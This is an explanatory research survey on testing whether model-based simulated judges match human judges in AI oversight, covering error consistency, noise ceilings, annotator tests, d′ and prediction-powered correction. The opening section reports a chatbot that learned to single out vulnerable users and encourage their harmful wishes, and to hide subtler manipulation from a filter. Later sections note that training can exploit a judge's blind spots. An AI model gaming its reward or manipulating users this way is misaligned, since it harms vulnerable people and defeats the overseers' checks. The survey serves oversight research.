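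In those experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made most of the users in the emotional support conversations respond sensibly, leaving a minority who were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the others appropriate advice. A random check could easily miss this, because at that rate a sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users.

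A simulated judge designed to represent the average person would miss this problem too, because the average person wouldn't reward the harmful advice. Training the chatbot on that judge wouldn't teach it to target vulnerable users, but testing with that judge couldn't show what would happen once real users' ratings became the reward.

Because the users were simulated, the study shows what a chatbot can learn if some people respond this way, but it doesn't measure how many do. Williams and colleagues say their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting, but they consider it plausible for certain minorities of users. They also wrote the signs of vulnerability into the users' descriptions, and real signs may be harder to detect.

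Mixing safety examples into the training to prevent the behaviour reduced the harm only a little, but it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using language models as judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filter didn't catch.

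## How to test a simulated judge against people

Researchers can compare a simulated judge with people in four ways, and each usually takes more data than the one before:

1. **Same accuracy.** The judge is right as often as people are.
2. **Same answers.** Case by case, the judge gives the verdicts that people give, including the wrong ones.
3. **Same response to a change of method.** If debate raises people's accuracy by ten points, it raises the judge's accuracy by about ten points too.
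4. **Same weaknesses under optimization.** The tricks that an AI learns in order to win the judge's approval also work on people, and people have no weaknesses that the judge lacks.

A simulated judge can fail an easier comparison with people and still pass a harder one. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the model judge was less accurate than people under both consultancy and debate, but the model and the people were each more accurate under debate than under consultancy. Which comparison matters depends on what the simulated judge will be used for.

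| Use of the simulated judge | What has to match people |
|---|---|
| Estimating how often people would approve an AI's answers | The overall rate, which a small human sample can correct |
| Labelling single answers, or inferring values from verdicts | The answers, case by case |
| Choosing between oversight methods | The response to a change of method |
| Training an AI, or arguing that an oversight method is safe | The weaknesses under optimization |

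A pilot experiment needs the least, provided that people repeat it before anyone relies on the result.

### Why equal accuracy proves little

Suppose a person and a model answer the same two-option questions and are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 58% of the questions, because both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%. But their agreement can range from 40%, if they never get the same question wrong, to 100%, if they get exactly the same questions wrong.

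Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two judges would agree on 58% of questions by chance, and they do agree on 58%, so their kappa is 0. If the model made exactly the same mistakes as the person, their kappa would be 1.

This calculation bases expected agreement on how often each judge is right. The more common form of kappa uses how often each judge picks each option. If both pick option A half the time, expected agreement under that form is only 50%, and the same two judges get a kappa of 0.16 because both are often right. Geirhos and colleagues introduced the form based on right and wrong answers in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, and called it error consistency. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025)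 starts from that form.

In the study of safety-related items by Shi and colleagues, the human committees and Sonnet had similar accuracy, and the error consistency between them works out to 0.39. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o without a persona had an error consistency of about 0.24 with the people it simulated. Adding a persona made it more accurate but roughly halved its error consistency.

When a question has more than two options, two judges can both be wrong and still give different answers. Error consistency counts this as agreement, so Goel and colleagues developed CAPA, which counts only identical answers as agreement. On four-option questions, two unrelated judges with 70% accuracy should agree 52% of the time (0.49 + 0.09/3), because when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong answer only a third of the time. CAPA also accounts for each judge's confidence, since two judges who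 give option A probabilities of 51% and 49% can reach different verdicts while holding almost the same opinion.

### The noise ceiling

People disagree with each other, so even an excellent simulation won't match every human verdict. Researchers call the best achievable match the noise ceiling, and it varies greatly between tasks. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses ten datasets that several people had labelled. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time about the sentiment of restaurant reviews, 66% of the time about which of two chatbot conversations was better, and 33% of the time about how two words were related. A model that matched individual annotators 66% of the time would be poor at judging the reviews' sentiment but as good as a person at comparing the conversations.

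A simulated judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose 80% of people would reject a certain answer. Two people chosen at random give the same verdict 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always rejects the answer matches a random person 80% of the time, while a model that rejects it 80% of the time, as people do, matches only 68%. The first model is better for producing labels but is a worse simulation, because it never accepts the answer, a mistake that one person in five makes.

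People also disagree with themselves. If someone rejects an answer nine times out of ten, two of their verdicts on it will match 82% of the time, and no simulation can correctly predict their next verdict more than 90% of the time. To measure how consistent people are, researchers have to give the same person the same case again, after waiting long enough for them to forget their first verdict.

The comparison shows whether disagreements between people are stable. If people repeat their own verdicts but differ from one another, a simulation might predict the differences from information about each person. If they contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, there are no stable differences to predict. An experiment that takes one verdict from each participant, like the one with detective stories, can't show which is the case.

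A model's consistency with itself is weak evidence that it agrees with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B repeated the same score 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but Llama's scores tracked human ratings less well than Qwen's.

A simulated judge can agree with people as well as people agree with each other and still make systematic errors. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) compared human and model grading of answers to riddles. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and model judges agreed with people at 0.79 to 0.81. But the model judges shared about two thirds of their errors, and together they accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. An AI trained against such judges could learn from those shared errors.

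### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the idea of a noise ceiling into a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases that they have all labelled:

1. Leave out one person. For each case, check whether the model or this person agrees better with the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of cases in which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share in which the person does at least as well as the model.
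3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the model, and is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the model does better than an expert on 10, the expert does better on 15, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 85% and the expert's is 90%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model still wins because the five-point difference is well within the limit. With an allowance of 0.1, it would not win, because 100 cases are too few to rule out a gap of ten points.

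A model can pass the test on one task with lower raw accuracy than on a task it fails. GPT-4o passed on word relations, where it matched the majority label only 38% of the time, but failed on chatbot conversations, where it matched 68% of the time. Results also differed within a dataset of skin lesions, where models passed on colour but did poorly on shape.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for datasets in which different people label different cases. It draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement among the three labels before and after the replacement. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, agreement with the model's label included must be reliably above 0.56.

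With step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each model raised this to 95. On a dataset about persuasion, none of the 11 models tested passed. Agreement among people on that dataset was 0.31, and including a model lowered it to 0.18 or less. This failure matters more than the successes on restaurant reviews for researchers who want to know which arguments sway people.

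Both tests favour models that give the typical human answer. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the task is to choose a category, a model does best on their measure by always predicting the majority vote. In 49 of the 71 passing combinations in *AltRA-Test*, agreement rose when a model replaced a person. Higher agreement is good for labelling, but in a simulation it can mean that the model is more consistent than people, as AlpacaFarm's first annotator was. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version that suits simulated judges better, in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much.

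### Sensitivity, bias and confidence

Signal detection theory measures how well a judge tells true claims from false ones separately from its readiness to say "yes". It assumes that each claim gives the judge some amount of evidence, x. For false claims, x follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For true claims, the spread is the same but the mean is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The judge accepts a claim if x is above a threshold. A larger d′ means less overlap between the distributions, so it measures the judge's sensitivity. Researchers calculate it as

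d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, z is 0 for 50% and 1 for 84%.

An unbiased judge sets the threshold halfway between the two means, at d′/2. The average true claim is then d′/2 above the threshold, so the judge accepts a share Φ(d′/2) of true claims, where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. By symmetry, it rejects the same share of false claims. Therefore

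accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

which is 69% when d′ is 1 and 84% when d′ is 2.

In the earlier example, one judge accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and the other accepts 60% and 10%. Both have a d′ of 1.53 (1.28 + 0.25). When half the claims are true, each judge is right 75% of the time, while an unbiased judge with the same d′ would be right 78% of the time.

The formula changes if the judge sees a true and a false claim side by side and has to choose between them, as in many debates. Accuracy is then Φ(d′/√2), or 76% when d′ is 1. A model that rates single claims and a person who chooses between pairs may have the same sensitivity but quite different scores, so researchers should convert both scores to d′ before comparing them.

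Models can err in different directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), language models looked for human rights violations in other models' responses. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by 14 or 20 to one, depending on the prompt, and by about five to one when the prompt included examples. These ratios also depend on how common violations were, so they aren't direct measures of bias. But if a few examples in the prompt can change the balance of errors this much, researchers need to check that balance separately from accuracy.

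Confidence needs its own measure, meta-d′, which shows how well a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge, who bases confidence on all the evidence behind the verdict, would need to show the observed pattern of confidence. Researchers divide meta-d′ by the judge's actual d′. A ratio of 1 means the judge's confidence reflects all the evidence that went into the verdict.

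For example, an ideal, unbiased judge with a d′ of 2 might be confident whenever the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the threshold. This judge would be confident in 52% of verdicts, and right in 96% of those and 72% of the rest. Another judge with the same d′ might be right 84% of the time whether confident or not. That judge's meta-d′ is zero, so giving extra weight to confident verdicts would not help.

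*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* shows that people were more accurate when they were more confident, though it doesn't report meta-d′. After reading a debate, people were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Some of the models given false beliefs were less accurate when they were more confident.

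### Testing changes of method and weaknesses

To find out whether debate helps people and a simulated judge equally, researchers have to estimate two effects and compare them, which takes more people than estimating one. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, debate helped the model more than it helped people, by 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, a researcher would need about 150 independent human verdicts with debate and 150 without it, even if debate's effect on the model were known exactly. Detecting a gap half as large would take about 600 of each.

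A less strict test is whether the effect has the same sign for model judges and people. Passing it is enough for choosing the better of two methods, but model judges don't always pass. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates when the model had no assigned belief. The fall was just short of statistical significance, but GPT-5.2 improved significantly on the same kind of question. One model's result is therefore weak evidence about people, even if the only question is whether debate helps.

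Testing whether a simulated judge has the same weaknesses as people requires two experiments. In one, researchers train an AI against the judge and show people its answers from several stages of training. If the judge approves more wrong answers as training continues but people don't, the judge has weaknesses that people lack. Wen and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with answers from before and after training, and found that people were fooled too.

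The other experiment tests whether arguments that fool people also fool the simulated judge. This is harder to arrange, because somebody has to find the arguments by testing them on people. One source would be the transcripts in which dishonest human consultants misled judges about science-fiction stories. Without this experiment, a developer can't rule out that people have weaknesses the simulated judge lacks.

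Ordinary test cases can't replace either experiment. If a researcher checks 300 outputs and none fools the simulated judge but not people, such outputs probably make up less than 1% of typical outputs. But optimization can find outputs this rare.

### Correcting a simulated judge with a small human sample

If researchers want only an average, such as how often people would approve a chatbot's answers, they can use a simulated judge with known faults and correct the result. One method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. The simulated judge evaluates a large set of cases, and people and the judge both evaluate a small random sample of the same kind:

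corrected estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − people's rate on the shared cases)

Suppose a model judge approves 78% of 10,000 answers. On 200 answers judged by both the model and people, the model approves 76% and people approve 66%. The model's approval rate is ten points too high, so the corrected estimate of human approval for the 10,000 answers is 68%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. For yes-or-no verdicts it is

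p(1 − p)/n + (D − b²)/m

where p is the judge's approval rate on the n cases in the large set, m is the number of shared cases, D is the share of them on which the judge and the person disagree, and b is the difference between their approval rates. In the example, the first term is tiny because n is 10,000. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 shared cases and depends on D, which the approval rates alone don't reveal.

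| Disagreement on the 200 shared cases | Corrected estimate, with 95% margin | Human verdicts needed for the same precision without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 68% ± 4.7 | About 400 |
| 20% | 68% ± 6.1 | About 230 |
| 30% | 68% ± 7.5 | About 150 |

The 200 human verdicts alone would give an estimate of 66% ± 6.6 percentage points. The simulated judge improves on that estimate only if it disagrees with people on fewer than about 23% of cases, so it is worth measuring agreement case by case even when only the average matters.

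An improved version, PPI++, avoids making the estimate worse by giving the judge less weight when it is unreliable:

estimate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the shared cases)

At λ = 1 this is the original method, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human verdicts. With 30% disagreement, the best λ in the example is about 0.3, and the result is slightly more precise than the human verdicts alone. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance in large samples than an older correction from medical testing, which uses the judge's rates of correct and false approval.

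The correction works only if the shared cases are a random sample of the ones the researcher cares about. If developers then train the chatbot against the judge, its answers change and the ten-point correction no longer applies. The method also gives a good estimate only of the average, and doesn't show which of the judge's 7,800 approvals people would reverse.

### Errors that models share

Agreement among several models doesn't show that people would agree too, because models often make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that the errors of more capable models were more alike, even after adjusting for accuracy and leaving out pairs from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found the strongest correlations among the most accurate models.

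A panel of models is less valuable when its members make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is roughly

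n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

People also share errors, but perhaps fewer than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier research for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. The human forecasters answered different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

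Shared errors can also make a judge overrate models like itself. Goel and colleagues had a Qwen model mark answers without an answer key. It judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%). All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even when accuracy was equal. A person might notice a mistake that the judge and the debater both make, so a debate experiment with related models can misrepresent human supervision.

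There is less evidence about whether models and people have the same biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that recent models that judge images as well as text are still swayed by the order of answers, and even more by their length, but it did not compare them with people in those tests. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites Chen and colleagues (2024) for the claim that human evaluators can be more biased than models. People and models can both favour an answer because it appeals to authority, for example, but they may be swayed in different cases and to different degrees. A better comparison would show both groups the same answers with and without an invented reference, and measure how much each group's approval changes.

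*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) offers some evidence of a closer match. People and models tended to fail on the same everyday reasoning problems, and changing a single word could affect both in similar ways. The paper also considers whether some participants used a language model to answer, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Hard limits

A model that saw the test questions in training can answer them more accurately than the people it simulates. If the training data also included the human labels, the model will match people on those cases but not on new ones. Calderon and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing mostly recent and little-known datasets, one of which is available only on request. Researchers can also write new questions and keep the human verdicts private.

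The human sample may not represent the people who will supervise AI. Carro and colleagues recruited native English speakers from an online platform, with approval ratings of at least 95% for earlier work. A trained employee who checks AI-written code every day may be better than these participants at spotting errors, or may have become used to approving them. Researchers can match a simulated judge only to the people they test, so they need to recruit people whose training and incentives are similar to those of the eventual supervisors.

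For questions without a right answer, accuracy and d′ have no meaning, so researchers can only compare the simulated judge's verdicts with people's. That comparison becomes uninformative when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass their test once human agreement was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A simulated judge that followed the larger of two groups with different values also usually passed, even though it misrepresented the smaller one. Researchers can run the test separately for each group, but that takes at least three labels per case from every group.

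Every result also applies only to the model version and prompt tested. Developers update commercial models and withdraw old ones, and a new version may judge differently. Researchers can avoid unannounced changes by keeping a copy of an open model. Otherwise, they can store a set of human verdicts and repeat the comparison after each update, as long as the set doesn't leak into the training data.

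The most serious gap is in tasks beyond human ability. Researchers can still ask people for verdicts on such tasks and compare them with a simulated judge's, because measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But they can't tell whether debate made anyone more accurate, or which approved answers were wrong. They also can't collect human reactions to arguments from AI systems that don't exist yet.

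Researchers can partly test a simulated judge on work that is too long or difficult for people to check fully by planting known errors in it and seeing whether people and the judge miss the same ones. They could make the errors gradually harder to find and see whether the judge's mistakes become less similar to people's. But researchers can only plant errors they can think of, and a more capable AI might make or exploit others.
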